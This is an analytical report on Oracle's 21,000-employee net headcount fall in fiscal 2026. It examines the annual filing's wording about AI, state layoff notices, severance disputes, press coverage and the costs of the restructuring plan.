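# Oracle's 21,000 job cuts in fiscal 2026 and the part played by AI

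## What Oracle disclosed in June 2026 and how the jobs were cut

Oracle, an American software and cloud-computing company, published its annual report for fiscal 2026 (1 June 2025 to 31 May 2026) on 22 June 2026. The report, *Form 10-K* (2026), puts the workforce at about 141,000 full-time employees, roughly 21,000 (13%) fewer than a year before. In it, Oracle told investors that adopting AI had already reduced its workforce. The company also spent $55.7 billion on capital projects that year, mainly data centres. Observers therefore disagree about what AI had to do with the cuts. AI tools may have taken over employees' work, or Oracle may have needed the money to build data centres where other companies run their AI. Much of the fall may also have come from the routine job cuts that large software companies make anyway.

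Oracle became known for database software, which large organisations use to store and search their records, and it still sells licences for that software with yearly support contracts. It also sells programs for accounting, personnel, supply chains and sales, the NetSuite suite for smaller firms, Oracle Health medical-records software, servers and storage machines, and consulting. Oracle increasingly delivers its software through the cloud, running it in data centres and charging customers for access. Cloud services grew from 37% of revenue in fiscal 2024 to 51% in fiscal 2026. Over the same period, the share of cloud revenue from applications fell from 65% to 47%. The rest of cloud revenue comes from Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, which rents out computing power, including the chips on which AI companies train and run their models. Infrastructure's share of Oracle's total revenue therefore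 rose from about 13% to about 27%.

### The two headcounts

A Form 10-K is the annual report that companies listed in the United States must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Oracle gives its headcount in the description of its business, outside the audited accounts. It reports the number of full-time employees on 31 May, rounded to thousands and broken down by place and line of business. It does not include the previous year's figure, so readers have to compare the report with the one for fiscal 2025 to find the change.

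| Full-time employees, thousands | May 2025 | May 2026 | Change | Change, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 162 | 141 | −21 | −13 |
| United States | 58 | 49 | −9 | −16 |
| Other countries | 104 | 92 | −12 | −12 |
| Research and development | 50 | 43 | −7 | −14 |
| Sales and marketing | 31 | 25 | −6 | −19 |
| Services | 37 | 34 | −3 | −8 |
| Cloud and software | 29 | 26 | −3 | −10 |
| General and administrative | 12 | 11 | −1 | −8 |
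| Hardware | 3 | 2 | −1 | −33 |

The percentages in the last column are calculated from rounded numbers, which makes them nearly useless for the small groups. If Oracle rounds to the nearest thousand, the "3" in the hardware row could mean anything from 2,500 to 3,499 people and the "2" anything from 1,500 to 2,499. The true fall could be one person or almost 2,000, or between zero and 57%, so the 33% figure is too imprecise to quote. The 8% for general and administrative staff is not much better, since the same arithmetic gives a range of zero to 16%.

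The larger groups hold up. Sales and marketing shrank by at least 16.4% and research and development by at most 15.8%, so sales lost proportionally more people even if every rounding went the other way. The American workforce likewise shrank faster than the foreign one on any rounding: it made up 36% of Oracle's staff in May 2025 and accounts for about 43% of the fall. (One label changed between the reports. What Oracle now calls "cloud and software" appeared in the older one as "cloud services and license support operations", and the comparison assumes that the two names cover the same people.)

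The mix of new and long-serving staff hardly changed. Average tenure was about eight years in both reports, and the share of employees with ten years or more of service went from 30% to 31%. This is weak evidence against the idea that Oracle mainly cut its newest recruits or its most expensive veterans, though average tenure can stay the same despite large changes at both ends of the range.

### Why 21,000 is not a number of layoffs

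The difference between two year-end headcounts is a net change. It combines everyone who left, for whatever reason, with everyone who arrived. Leaving aside businesses bought or sold, the relation is:

layoffs = fall in headcount + new hires − resignations and retirements

The same fall in headcount could result from very different numbers of layoffs. In a hypothetical year when 10,000 people resigned or retired, Oracle would have had to lay off 16,000 people to end up 21,000 down if it hired 5,000, or 26,000 if it hired 15,000. Oracle has published no count of layoffs, and outsiders can't work one out without knowing how many people it hired and how many left on their own.

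Oracle kept hiring in fiscal 2026. It reported that it filled 20% of its open posts above entry level from inside the company that year, down from 29% the year before. It did not say how many posts there were or how many of the rest it filled, but a company that fills only a fifth of its vacancies internally is normally recruiting outside for many of the others. The number of layoffs could therefore as easily be above 21,000 as below it.

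Much of the press coverage blurred this distinction. Reuters' *Oracle workforce shrinks by about 21,000 employees amid AI adoption* (2026) has an accurate headline, but Cyprus Mail ran the same agency text under a looser one, *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs in fiscal 2026 amid AI-driven transition* (2026). The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) also has a loose headline, though its opening paragraph uses the phrase "net reduction". In the Seattle Times, Halverson's *Oracle Laid Off 741 Seattle Employees in One Year* (2026) says that Oracle disclosed cutting 21,000 jobs. These versions are defensible if a "job" means a post on the payroll, because there are 21,000 fewer of those. Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (2026) is wrong, because it treats the difference between the headcounts as a firmer figure for the number of people who lost their jobs.

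### The rounds of 2025

Oracle filed layoff notices with state governments and told investors about a restructuring plan and its cost. Accounts of which teams lost people, how many jobs were cut in each country and how managers chose whom to lay off come from employees, analysts and unnamed sources. Oracle generally declined to comment on those accounts.

The first official records of the cuts date from 13 August 2025, ten weeks into Oracle's financial year. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires employers with 100 or more staff to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs and plant closures, and state governments publish the notices. The California employment department's *WARN report for 7/1/25 to 6/30/26* lists three Oracle entries with that date: 143 people in Redwood City, 101 in Santa Clara and 45 in Pleasanton. Oracle also filed notice of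 161 layoffs in Seattle, and GeekWire, a local technology site, reported that the company had more than 4,000 employees in the region.

Notices of this kind contain little information about the work people did. GeekWire relied for that on the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, which had reported job losses in the United States, Canada and India among Oracle Cloud Infrastructure teams, data-centre technicians, and project managers for AI and machine learning. If that report is right, Oracle's first cuts of the year included jobs in the business it was expanding, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that old software divisions were shrinking so that the AI business could grow.

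A second set of notices followed on 2 September, covering 254 people at the same three Californian sites. Oracle also gave notice to 101 more people in Seattle, and GeekWire found LinkedIn posts from engineers and salespeople who had lost their jobs. Eurofound, the European Union agency that records large restructurings, lists an announced plan to cut more than 3,000 positions worldwide, including 404 in Romania, starting on 3 November 2025 and expected to end two months later. It names Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, Oracle Health and corporate staff among the affected units, and the United States, India, the Philippines and Canada among the other countries. The 3,000 positions equal about a seventh of the year's net fall of 21,000. Unless resignations account for most of the rest, most of the cuts came later.

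### The emails of 31 March 2026

By early March the press expected larger cuts. Bloomberg reported on 5 March, citing unnamed sources, that Oracle planned to cut thousands of jobs across several divisions, including some it expected AI to make redundant. The Next Web (2026) later repeated the report, which Oracle did not confirm. On 9 March, *Oracle is under pressure from more than $100 billion in debt* (Gerut, 2026) already counted massive layoffs among the company's difficulties. Oracle itself gave investors only a cost estimate. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Oracle laying off thousands of workers to cut costs amid AI push*, a March filing put the total cost of the company's fiscal 2026 restructuring plan at up to $2.1 billion, mostly for severance and related expenses.

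Oracle sent the emails on Tuesday 31 March. Employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and elsewhere said they received them at about six in the morning, from a sender named "Oracle Leadership". Workers told The Washington Times (2026) that neither human resources nor their managers had warned them, and that they lost access to company systems almost at once. Business Today's *Today is your last working day* (2026) takes its title from the message, in which Oracle wrote that it had eliminated the recipient's role after considering its "current business needs", as part of "a broader organizational change". The passages that news outlets quoted did not mention AI. Employees who signed their termination papers would be eligible for severance.

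How many people got the email is still unknown. CNBC's two sources spoke of thousands, and CTV News' *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports* adds that Oracle declined to comment on that report. The investment bank TD Cowen estimated 20,000 to 30,000. The Next Web described this as roughly 18% of the workforce, which matches only the top of the range, since 20,000 out of 162,000 is 12%. In June, Engadget said the spring reports had ranged from 10,000 to 30,000. The published headcounts fall well within that range but do not confirm any figure in it, for the reasons already given and because they also cover the August and September rounds.

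The largest number reported for a single country was for India. Business Today's *Oracle lays off thousands globally, India cuts may reach 12,000* (2026) also said another round was expected within a month. Oracle's table shows that its workforce outside the United States fell by about 12,000 in the whole year. If India alone lost that many, then staffing in the other foreign offices was flat overall, hiring abroad made up for their losses, or some notice periods ran past 31 May. The 12,000 is therefore possible, but Romania's 404 and the reported losses in Canada, Mexico and the Philippines make it harder to accept as a net figure.

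The reports broadly agree on which teams were cut. Business Today, drawing on Business Insider and LinkedIn posts, listed Oracle Health, sales, cloud, customer success (the staff who help existing customers use what they have bought) and NetSuite. Employees posting on Reddit and on Blind, an anonymous network for office workers, described cuts of at least 30% in some units. The Next Web's *Oracle’s workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout* (2026) names two of them, Revenue and Health Sciences, and SaaS and Virtual Operations Services. These accounts are a poor guide to the average, because people from badly hit teams have more reason to post than people from teams that escaped. They are still compatible with the filed figures, since a 19% fall across all of sales and marketing could include individual teams that lost a third. CPA Practice Advisor's *Oracle Cuts Thousands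 of Jobs in Latest Sign of Tough Times* noted in the spring that Oracle had not said publicly how many jobs it was cutting. Oracle declined to comment for that article too.

### What the official notices add up to

The state notices are the strongest evidence of layoffs, because Oracle filed them itself and they count people losing their jobs rather than a change in headcount. Late on 31 March, Oracle notified Washington state of 491 layoffs, which it described as a "reduction in force and other terminations", and said that its Seattle sites would stay open. Most of those people worked at two downtown offices, according to KIRO 7's *Tech company Oracle announces nearly 500 layoffs in Seattle*. Oracle had about 3,800 employees in the Seattle area the previous autumn, according to a LinkedIn figure in GeekWire's *Oracle cuts 491 jobs in Washington state as it embraces AI-led engineering* (2026).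 A day later, Oracle filed notices for 702 people in California, including 50 in Santa Monica. WARN Firehose, a commercial site that collects state filings, lists a third large notice, for 539 people in Kansas City, Missouri, in *Oracle Layoffs & WARN Notices* (2026).

| Date of notice | Place | People |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2025 | California (three sites) | 289 |
| 13 August 2025 | Seattle | 161 |
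| 2 September 2025 | California (three sites) | 254 |
| September 2025 | Seattle | 101 |
| 31 March 2026 | Washington state | 491 |
| 1 April 2026 | California (four sites) | 702 |
| Spring 2026 | Kansas City, Missouri | 539 |
| Sum of these notices | | 2,537 |

Other totals differ from this one. WARN Firehose gives 2,207 for 2026 alone, but that includes both a notice for 491 people in Seattle and one for 475 in "Seattle and Remote", which look like two versions of the same layoff. Halverson's count of 741 for the Seattle area between August and March supports that reading, since it is the sum of 161, 101, 475 and a small notice for 4, and excludes the 491. Without the double count, the large notices of spring 2026 total about 1,700.

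Oracle's American workforce shrank by 9,000, and even the full 2,537 is little more than a quarter of that. Oracle's choice not to replace some people who resigned would explain part of the gap. So would layoffs that companies don't legally have to announce, since the requirement depends on how many people lose their jobs at one site. The table is also incomplete. It leaves out a few very small filings, and the recent notices on WARN Firehose's page include none from Texas, where Oracle has its headquarters. The notices still establish a minimum without relying on anonymous sources, because Oracle itself told three states that it was laying off about 2,500 people.

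The timing of the spring notices also affects the headline number. The layoffs in Washington and California took effect on 1 June 2026, one day after Oracle counted its staff. The email had told people that 31 March was their last working day, but those with a right to 60 days' notice remained employed on paper for two more months, so 1,193 people may still have been on the books on 31 May. Oracle does not say in its workforce passage whether it counts employees under notice. If it does, the 141,000 includes around a thousand people who had not worked since March, and the number of people actually at work fell by closer to 22,000.

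### Severance, notice and the workers' claims

Oracle offered its American staff four weeks' pay plus one week for each year of service, up to 26 weeks, according to former employees who spoke to the news site TechCrunch. NDTV's *Laid-Off Oracle Employees Tried To Negotiate Severance After Mass Job Cuts* summarises that reporting. One former employee said that Oracle counted the two months of pay due under the WARN Act as part of the severance rather than adding it on top. On that account, someone with eight years at the company, the average tenure, would get twelve weeks' pay, but about eight and a half of those weeks would be the 60 days of notice pay, leaving three and a half weeks of severance in the ordinary sense. Employees also forfeited company stock that Oracle had promised them but not yet handed over, a serious loss in an industry where stock can be a large part of pay.

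In April, a group of people who had lost their jobs organised and made demands of Oracle in the *Letter from Current and Former Oracle Employees of Oracle* (2026), signed by "The Core Group". They asked for sixteen weeks' pay plus two for each year of service, as well as notice pay. The same eight-year employee would have received 32 weeks, before notice pay. They also wanted Oracle to hand over all stock due within six months and to pay for six months of health insurance, which they said ended ten days after the layoff notice. They asked Oracle to keep holders of H-1B visas, whose right to stay in the country depends on having an employer, formally employed until at least 1 June. They also made demands about the legal waivers in the severance agreement and asked for a review of every dismissal of someone on or just back from protected medical or family leave. The group gave Oracle until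 21 April to acknowledge the letter and said its members would otherwise take their stories to the public.

Their most specific legal complaint was about remote work. The notice rules depend on the number of job losses at each site, so an employee listed as remote may not count towards any site and may get no 60-day notice. The group wrote that Oracle had classified people as remote to avoid the rules, in many cases retroactively and without telling them. It said many had received nine days' notice while colleagues on the same team got the full period. Some of the employees in TechCrunch's story lived near an Oracle office, worked there part of the week and had not known that the company considered them remote. The group argued that such people count, for legal purposes, towards the office they reported to.

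Oracle's notice in Washington state complicates the complaint because it expressly covered remote workers in the state as well as staff at the Seattle offices. Oracle evidently did not exclude all remote workers, and whether it lawfully excluded the others depends on personnel records that only the company and the employees have. The law firm Strauss Borrelli invited people Oracle had laid off in Kansas City to discuss possible claims under the WARN Act. The invitation shows that lawyers saw a possible case, but it is not a lawsuit or a judgment.

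The group had little bargaining power. Its organisers claimed more than 200 confirmed signers and over 600 people in conversation, while TechCrunch counted at least 90 names on a public petition. By either count, the group was a small share of the thousands who had lost their jobs. None of Oracle's American employees belong to a union, and the company declined to negotiate.

### Three explanations

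The notices and emails establish that Oracle laid off a large number of people, most of them probably in the spring, and they leave the reason open. Three accounts compete, and each could be true of some of the jobs:

- **Substitution explanation:** the jobs went because AI tools now do the work or let fewer people do it.
- **Funding explanation:** the jobs went to free cash for data centres, whether or not AI could do the work.
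- **Reorganisation explanation:** the jobs went for ordinary reasons, such as weak products, an acquisition or new management.

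## What the filing says caused the cuts

Oracle gives its headcount on page 10 of its annual report but doesn't explain anywhere in it why the company employed 21,000 fewer people than a year before. It does explain its restructuring in three places: the list of risks on page 22, the managers' account of the year's results on pages 49 and 50, and the notes to the accounts on page 86. Only the first and third explanations mention AI.

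### The warning about restructurings

Oracle's 10-K has about twenty pages of risk factors, passages in which the company warns investors of things that could harm it. Under the heading "Our periodic workforce restructurings and reorganizations can be disruptive", Oracle says it has a restructuring plan in place and may start new ones. It says it is adjusting its workforce in response to management changes, product changes, performance issues, changes in strategy, acquisitions and "other internal and external considerations". In the sentence that made the news, it says the adoption and deployment of AI across its operations "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce".

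Oracle's fiscal 2025 report used the same heading and the same list of reasons, word for word, but had no sentence about AI. The list is therefore poor evidence about the fiscal 2026 cuts, since Oracle also used it in a year with far smaller restructuring costs. The AI sentence is better evidence because Oracle chose to add it for fiscal 2026.

Oracle made two smaller edits to the same passage. In the older version, Oracle said that it "periodically" restructures, while in the new one it describes an existing plan under which it "will continue to make" adjustments. Oracle also shortened a warning of "temporarily reduced productivity while employees adjust to the restructuring" to "reduced productivity", removing the assurance that the loss would pass. This second edit is at most weak evidence against the view that AI tools had smoothly taken over the work, because lawyers draft risk factors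 to cover bad outcomes and have little reason to keep a reassuring adverb.

The sentence about AI begins with "In addition", so on a literal reading the reductions due to AI come on top of those made under the plan. They could then include posts that Oracle left empty after people resigned, which would lower the headcount without any layoff. But the next paragraph calls everything above it "these types of restructurings", and in the notes to the accounts Oracle includes AI in the plan. The literal reading is possible, but Oracle probably didn't word the sentence that precisely.

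The neighbouring risk factor, about losing key employees and failing to hire new ones, also mentions AI. Oracle warns that AI tools may require new skills and that it "may not be successful in reskilling current employees". It also says that people with expertise in AI computing have become harder to recruit and keep. Neither statement appears in the matching passage from fiscal 2025. Elsewhere in the 2026 report, Oracle says it has spent heavily on AI "infrastructure and headcount", so AI is evidently adding jobs at the company as well as removing them.

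The reskilling warning suggests that AI could lead to job losses even if it does none of the work of the people dismissed. A company that wants different skills can dismiss people who lack them and hire people who have them. The fall in the share of vacancies that Oracle filled internally would fit that pattern, but it would also fit several others. The training figures show no great effort to retrain staff instead. Oracle added AI to the subjects it teaches its staff, but total training fell from 4.7 million hours to 4.2 million. That is about 29 hours for each person employed at the end of fiscal 2025 and 30 for each person employed a year later. The second figure overstates training per person, because Oracle employed more people for most of the year than it did at the end.

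### The note to the accounts

In Note 7, on restructuring costs, Oracle describes the 2026 Restructuring Plan as a way to carry out "certain strategic measures" and make operations more efficient, "including through the adoption and integration of AI technologies across certain functions".

The note describes AI as one of the ways the plan is supposed to improve efficiency. That wording doesn't mean the tools were already working when people lost their jobs. Managers could have cut a team first and counted on AI to fill the gap later. In the risk factor, Oracle makes the stronger claim that AI has already reduced its workforce.

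The note is more useful for dating the change, because Oracle also explains the plan in its quarterly reports. Oracle's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the three months to 31 August gives the aim as improving efficiency "due to our acquisitions and certain other operational activities". Oracle repeated those words in its report for the period to 30 November. The 2026 annual report also uses them for the previous plan, which Oracle adopted in fiscal 2024, so they were not written for this one.

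| Report | Plan | Reasons in the restructuring note |
|---|---|---|
| 10-Q to 31 August 2025 | 2026 | Efficiency, because of acquisitions and other operational activities |
| 10-Q to 30 November 2025 | 2026 | The same |
| 10-K to 31 May 2026 | 2026 | Strategic measures and efficiency, including through AI |
| 10-K to 31 May 2026 | 2024 | Efficiency, because of acquisitions and other operational activities |

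Oracle therefore changed its explanation of a plan already under way, removing acquisitions and adding strategy and AI. The change looks deliberate rather than part of a general edit, because Oracle kept the old wording for the 2024 plan a few lines further down the same page.

Oracle first mentioned AI in the note in either the 10-Q of March 2026 or the 10-K, the two reports that followed November's. March is plausible. According to Stocktwits' *Oracle Quietly Raises Restructuring Fund By $500M* (2026), Oracle filed that 10-Q on 11 March and used it to raise the plan's expected cost from $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion. The day before, Oracle had said in its results announcement that AI code generation was letting it reorganise product development into smaller teams. In the annual report, Oracle also says that management "further supplemented" the plan. That phrase does not appear in the two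 earlier quarterly notes and presumably refers to the increase.

By 30 November, Oracle had recorded $826 million of expense under the plan, or 46% of the year's total, while telling investors that the reasons were acquisitions and operational activities. That period includes the layoffs of August and September 2025. Either AI was a reason from the start and Oracle had not mentioned it, or AI became a reason when the company enlarged the plan, and the June wording also covers the earlier cuts. The second possibility seems more likely given the timing. AI would then still be a stated reason for the larger round of cuts, which began on 31 March, but any claim that it was a reason for all 21,000 would be weaker.

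### Management's discussion

Oracle does not name AI as a cause of the cuts in management's discussion, the part of the 10-K where managers explain the year's results. It says it adopted both the 2026 plan and the 2024 plan "in order to restructure and further improve efficiencies in our operations". Most of the 2026 plan's initiatives, according to Oracle, served its "continued emphasis" on developing, marketing, selling and delivering cloud products. Oracle also says it put some of the savings into people and places better suited to the cloud business, including its "second-generation cloud infrastructure".

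Oracle's explanation of the cost is close to circular. Restructuring and other expenses were almost five times the previous year's, which Oracle attributes to "higher restructuring expenses from actions we took in fiscal 2026".

The passage's silence on AI should carry little weight, because it reads like text that Oracle carries over from one year to the next. It gives a single purpose for two plans adopted two years apart. A "continued" emphasis on the cloud could describe almost any year of the past decade at Oracle, and the company has called its cloud "second-generation" since 2018. The simplest explanation is that Oracle updated the risk factor and the note but not this section.

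The omission is still some evidence that AI was not the main reason for the largest restructuring expense in at least three years. Managers and lawyers review this explanation of expenses every year, and they could have copied a sentence about AI from elsewhere in the same report.

The filing's sentence about the cloud also refers to "the majority of the initiatives", not the majority of the job cuts, and one initiative might remove far more people than another. The emphasis on the cloud could also involve AI. Renting out chips for AI is the fastest-growing part of Oracle's cloud business, so Oracle could be moving staff and money towards AI customers, whether or not its own employees used AI.

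### What the law requires of each passage

The rules help explain these differences, because they set a separate task for each part of the report. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the parts outside the financial statements, requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment in them speculative or risky. "Material" means, roughly, that a reasonable investor would probably consider the information important. Companies don't have to say how large a risk is or rank its causes. Item 105 therefore required Oracle to warn that restructurings might disrupt its business, but not to explain the job cuts.

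The rule on workforce disclosure is even looser. Since 2020, Item 101 has required companies to describe their "human capital resources" where this is material to understanding the business. The description must include the number of employees and any measures or objectives that managers focus on to run the company. The SEC deliberately let each company choose its measures. The item does not require companies to disclose the number of layoffs, the resignation rate or the reason for a fall in headcount.

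Companies can also change their measures from year to year, which makes comparison harder. In fiscal 2025, Oracle reported that 83% of its employees took part in its annual staff survey. A year later it gave a count instead, "more than 105,000", leaving readers to calculate the percentage. That would be about 74% of the workforce at the end of the year or 65% at the start, so the participation rate fell on either basis.

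Stricter rules apply to the other two passages. Item 303 requires management's discussion to give the underlying reasons for material changes in the accounts, in numbers as well as words. American accounting standards require a company that records the costs of an exit plan to describe the facts and circumstances that led to it, which is why Note 7 contains a reason. Unlike the risk factors and management's discussion, the note is part of the audited financial statements. But auditors test whether a company has recorded the right amount of severance in the right year, and they have no practical way to check whether it dismissed a team because of a software tool.

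### "Have resulted" and "may"

The risk factor's sentence about AI combines a statement of past fact ("have resulted") with a forecast ("may continue to result"), and the two have different legal standing. At the front of the 10-K, Oracle states that everything in it "other than statements of historical fact" is forward-looking, and lists "may" and "continues" among the words that mark such statements.

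The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour that shields companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements. A statement is protected if the company labelled it as forward-looking and set meaningful warnings beside it, or if the investor cannot prove that the company knew it was false. Oracle claimed this protection in its August 2025 quarterly report for statements including the savings it expected from the 2026 plan. The safe harbour does not cover forecasts inside the financial statements themselves, such as the estimate in Note 7 of what the plan will cost.

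Statements of fact do not have this protection. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits a company from making an untrue statement of a material fact, or from omitting a material fact if the omission makes what it did say misleading. An investor who sues must also show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, that investors relied on the statement, and that it caused them a financial loss. The SEC can bring a case without proving reliance or loss. Oracle's chief executives and finance chief must also personally certify that, to their knowledge, the annual report contains no untrue statement of a material fact.

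All this makes "have resulted" a more serious statement than a line in an interview, and it is reasonable to believe that AI reduced Oracle's workforce to some extent. But the sentence carried little legal risk. To prove it false, someone would have to show that AI had led to no reductions at all, and Oracle could truthfully have written the same words after shrinking a single support team. A plaintiff might argue instead that the sentence exaggerated AI's role, but Oracle did not say what share of the cuts AI caused, and it had listed several other reasons just before.

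Oracle probably faced more risk in leaving the past tense out. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over a risk factor that described the misuse of users' data as something that could happen, when Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Lawyers who know that case have good reason to write "have" as soon as a risk has materialised, even on a small scale. Oracle uses the construction throughout its risk factors. For example, it "has faced, and may continue to face" trouble finding power for its data centres, and the sentence about restructuring costs had the same form in 2025. The past tense is good evidence that AI led to some job cuts at Oracle, but it gives almost no indication of how many.

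### What the wording leaves out

Oracle doesn't say how many jobs were lost to AI, which employees' work changed, which tools were involved, or when the reductions took place. The phrase "have resulted" gives no starting date, so some of the reductions could have happened in an earlier year.

The filing is also unclear about how widely Oracle is using AI. Oracle says in the risk factor that it is deploying AI "across our operations", but in the note it says that it is adopting AI "across certain functions". The first phrase suggests the whole company, and the second suggests only parts of it, which Oracle doesn't identify. The table in Note 7 doesn't resolve this, because it divides the plan's costs by line of business and not by cause. Many of the costs aren't assigned to a line of business at all. CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth* reported in March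 that about half the costs up to then fell under "other", which Oracle uses mainly for severance outside its operating segments.

The phrase "results in" is also vague. It applies if a program answers the questions that a support agent used to answer, or if programmers write more code with AI tools and managers decide they need fewer programmers. It could also cover managers who cut a department because they expect AI to help next year, or a company that drops staff whose skills no longer suit it. These cases differ a good deal in how much work AI has taken over, and only the first two clearly fit the substitution explanation.

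Oracle does not say in any of the three passages that it cut jobs to free cash for data centres. It comes closest in management's discussion, where it says that investments in the cloud business offset some of the plan's savings. In another risk factor, Oracle warns that its spending on data centres could force it to "reduce, delay or reprioritize other investments", but it does not mention staff there. The phrase "deployment of AI technologies across our operations" could just about include installing AI chips in data centres for customers, but in a paragraph about a shrinking workforce it much more naturally means Oracle's own use of AI. Oracle's stated reasons therefore offer very little support for the funding explanation, and its supporters have to rely on the company's financial accounts.

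### What the headlines made of it

The news coverage of 23 June shortened these passages, and some of it changed their meaning. *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, SEC filing blames AI* (Stan, 2026), an article for The Next Web, states in its summary that Oracle explicitly cites AI adoption as "the cause of job losses". Oracle did name AI explicitly, but "the cause" is wrong because Oracle added AI to a list of other reasons and never connected either the list or AI to the figure of 21,000. Oracle's wording means that AI caused at least some of the job losses, and probably not all of them, but it doesn't show what share.

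The summary of Human Resources Director's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs as AI reshapes tech workforce* (2026) also links too much of the cost to AI, referring to "$1.8 billion in restructuring costs tied to AI adoption". Oracle used the word "including" to present AI as one part of the plan, and it had recorded almost half of those costs before it added AI to its explanation.

The 10-K does not go as far as saying that AI directly replaced the people who left. None of the three passages uses the word "replace" or describes a task that a person used to do and a program now does. Someone could infer replacement from other evidence, such as what executives have said about writing code with AI.

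Other outlets were more careful about the cause. TechRadar's *Oracle says AI strategy partly responsible for 21,000 redundancies* (Hale, 2026) is right to say "partly", but wrong to say "redundancies", since 21,000 is the net change in headcount. Engadget accurately called AI "one of the reasons". Verdict's *Oracle slashes 21000 jobs* gives the fullest account, including Oracle's other reasons alongside AI. However, it presents these as Oracle's reasons for the year's job reductions, when all of them except AI had appeared in the same words the year before.

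## What the cuts cost and how much they save

Oracle recorded $1,838 million of restructuring and other expenses in fiscal 2026. A small part of that was unrelated to the job cuts, and Oracle still owed almost a third of the rest at the end of the year, though some news reports treated the whole sum as already paid. Oracle does not say in its annual report how much the cuts will save, so any estimate depends on what one assumes an employee costs.

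### The parts of the bill

In Note 7, Oracle divides the total into $1,779 million of restructuring expense and $59 million of other items. The figures for fiscal 2025 were $299 million and $75 million, so restructuring expense rose almost sixfold. The other items are mostly bookkeeping. Oracle's report for the quarter to August 2025 still listed them separately, and they included adjustments to the accounts of businesses it had bought.

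Oracle recorded $1,804 million for the 2026 Restructuring Plan, initially $1,640 million and then another $164 million as its estimates changed. Its total restructuring expense was lower, at $1,779 million, because it subtracted $25 million that it had set aside under older plans and turned out not to need.

| 2026 plan at 31 May 2026, $ million | Recorded | Paid | Still owed | Left to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
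| Cloud and software | 659 | 439 | 219 | 127 |
| Services | 307 | 157 | 149 | 92 |
| Hardware | 78 | 49 | 29 | 5 |
| Outside the segments | 760 | 591 | 170 | 75 |
| Total | 1,804 | 1,236 | 567 | 299 |

(Currency adjustments explain the differences of $1 million between the columns.)

The largest row, $760 million, covers costs that Oracle doesn't assign to any of its three business segments. Research and development and administrative costs are unassigned, so the row is probably in large part severance for engineers and office staff. Those two groups account for about 8,000 of the 21,000 jobs, or 38%, and the row accounts for 42% of the plan's cost. Severance for salespeople is harder to identify in the table, because Oracle charges most of their costs to the segment whose products they sell.

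### Expense and cash

A company records severance as an expense when it takes on the obligation, often months before it pays, and the unpaid part stays on its balance sheet as a liability. By 31 May 2026 Oracle had paid $1,236 million under the plan and still owed $567 million.

TechSpot's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, admits AI is reducing its workforce* is inexact when it refers to "$1.8 billion in severance payments and other restructuring costs", because Oracle paid $1,341 million during the year, including $105 million for older plans. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Oracle plans more layoffs weeks after spending most of its $2.1 billion* is also inexact. Oracle had recorded 86% of that budget but paid out only 59%.

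The distinction matters most for the funding explanation, which is about cash. In fiscal 2026 the cuts used cash that Oracle could otherwise have spent on data centres. Oracle owed $653 million under all its plans at the end of the year and classed $581 million of that as due within twelve months. Much of the remaining bill therefore falls in fiscal 2027, when the savings should also arrive.

### How the plan grew

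Oracle started the plan in the summer of 2025, expecting it to cost $1,614 million. It kept that estimate in its November report and raised it by $489 million in March. The February figures below come from CRN's report on the March filing. The last quarter's expense is the year's total minus the expense for the first nine months.

| End of quarter | Expected total, $ million | Recorded in the quarter | Recorded so far |
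|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 1,614 | 415 | 415 |
| 30 November 2025 | 1,614 | 411 | 826 |
| 28 February 2026 | about 2,100 | 156 | 982 |
| 31 May 2026 | 2,103 | 822 | 1,804 |

Oracle needed the increase because it had $632 million left under the old estimate at the end of February and recorded $822 million in costs over the next three months, which included the emails of 31 March. About 60% of the increase went to cloud and software, where the expected cost rose from $484 million to $786 million.

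The quarterly figures also suggest that the 2025 cuts were larger than the press coverage implied. Oracle recorded slightly more expense in the first half of the year than in the quarter when the emails went out. This is weak evidence, because accounting rules can require a company to record severance once it is probable and measurable, even if employees hear about it later. The cash payments are stronger evidence. By 30 November, Oracle had already paid $455 million under the plan. The largest figure announced for that autumn was Eurofound's, at just over 3,000 positions. Split among only 3,000 people, the money would have come to about $152,000 each, so more people had probably left by then than public notices and news reports recorded.

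### The cost of each job

Dividing the plan's $1,804 million by the net fall of 21,000 employees gives about $86,000 per job. This is the cost of reducing the payroll by one job, which can differ a lot from the average cost of a layoff. If Oracle laid off 15,000 people and the rest of the fall came from resignations, the average would be about $120,000 per layoff. If it laid off 26,000 and hired new people for some of the jobs, the average would be about $69,000.

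A smaller uncertainty comes from the 1,193 people whose layoffs took effect the day after the headcount. Oracle had presumably already recorded their severance, and counting them among the lost jobs lowers the figure to about $81,000.

Even so, $86,000 is surprisingly high. On a salary of $150,000, the twelve weeks' pay that Oracle reportedly offered American employees of average tenure would come to about $35,000, and the maximum of 26 weeks to $75,000. Severance can cost more in European countries with strong job protection, but it probably costs much less in India, where the press reported the largest cuts. Oracle also includes the cost of ending contracts in its restructuring expense, though it says the segments' share is mainly severance.

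Another possibility is that Oracle laid off well over 21,000 people and hired others. The high average cost per person is modest evidence for that, but extra layoffs can't fully explain it. If Oracle had laid off 30,000 people, the top of TD Cowen's range, the average would still be about $60,000.

The bill also leaves out the expense Oracle avoids when departing employees forfeit stock they have not yet received. In the first half of fiscal 2026, Oracle reported forfeited and cancelled awards covering 16 million shares. It did not say how much of that stock had belonged to people it laid off.

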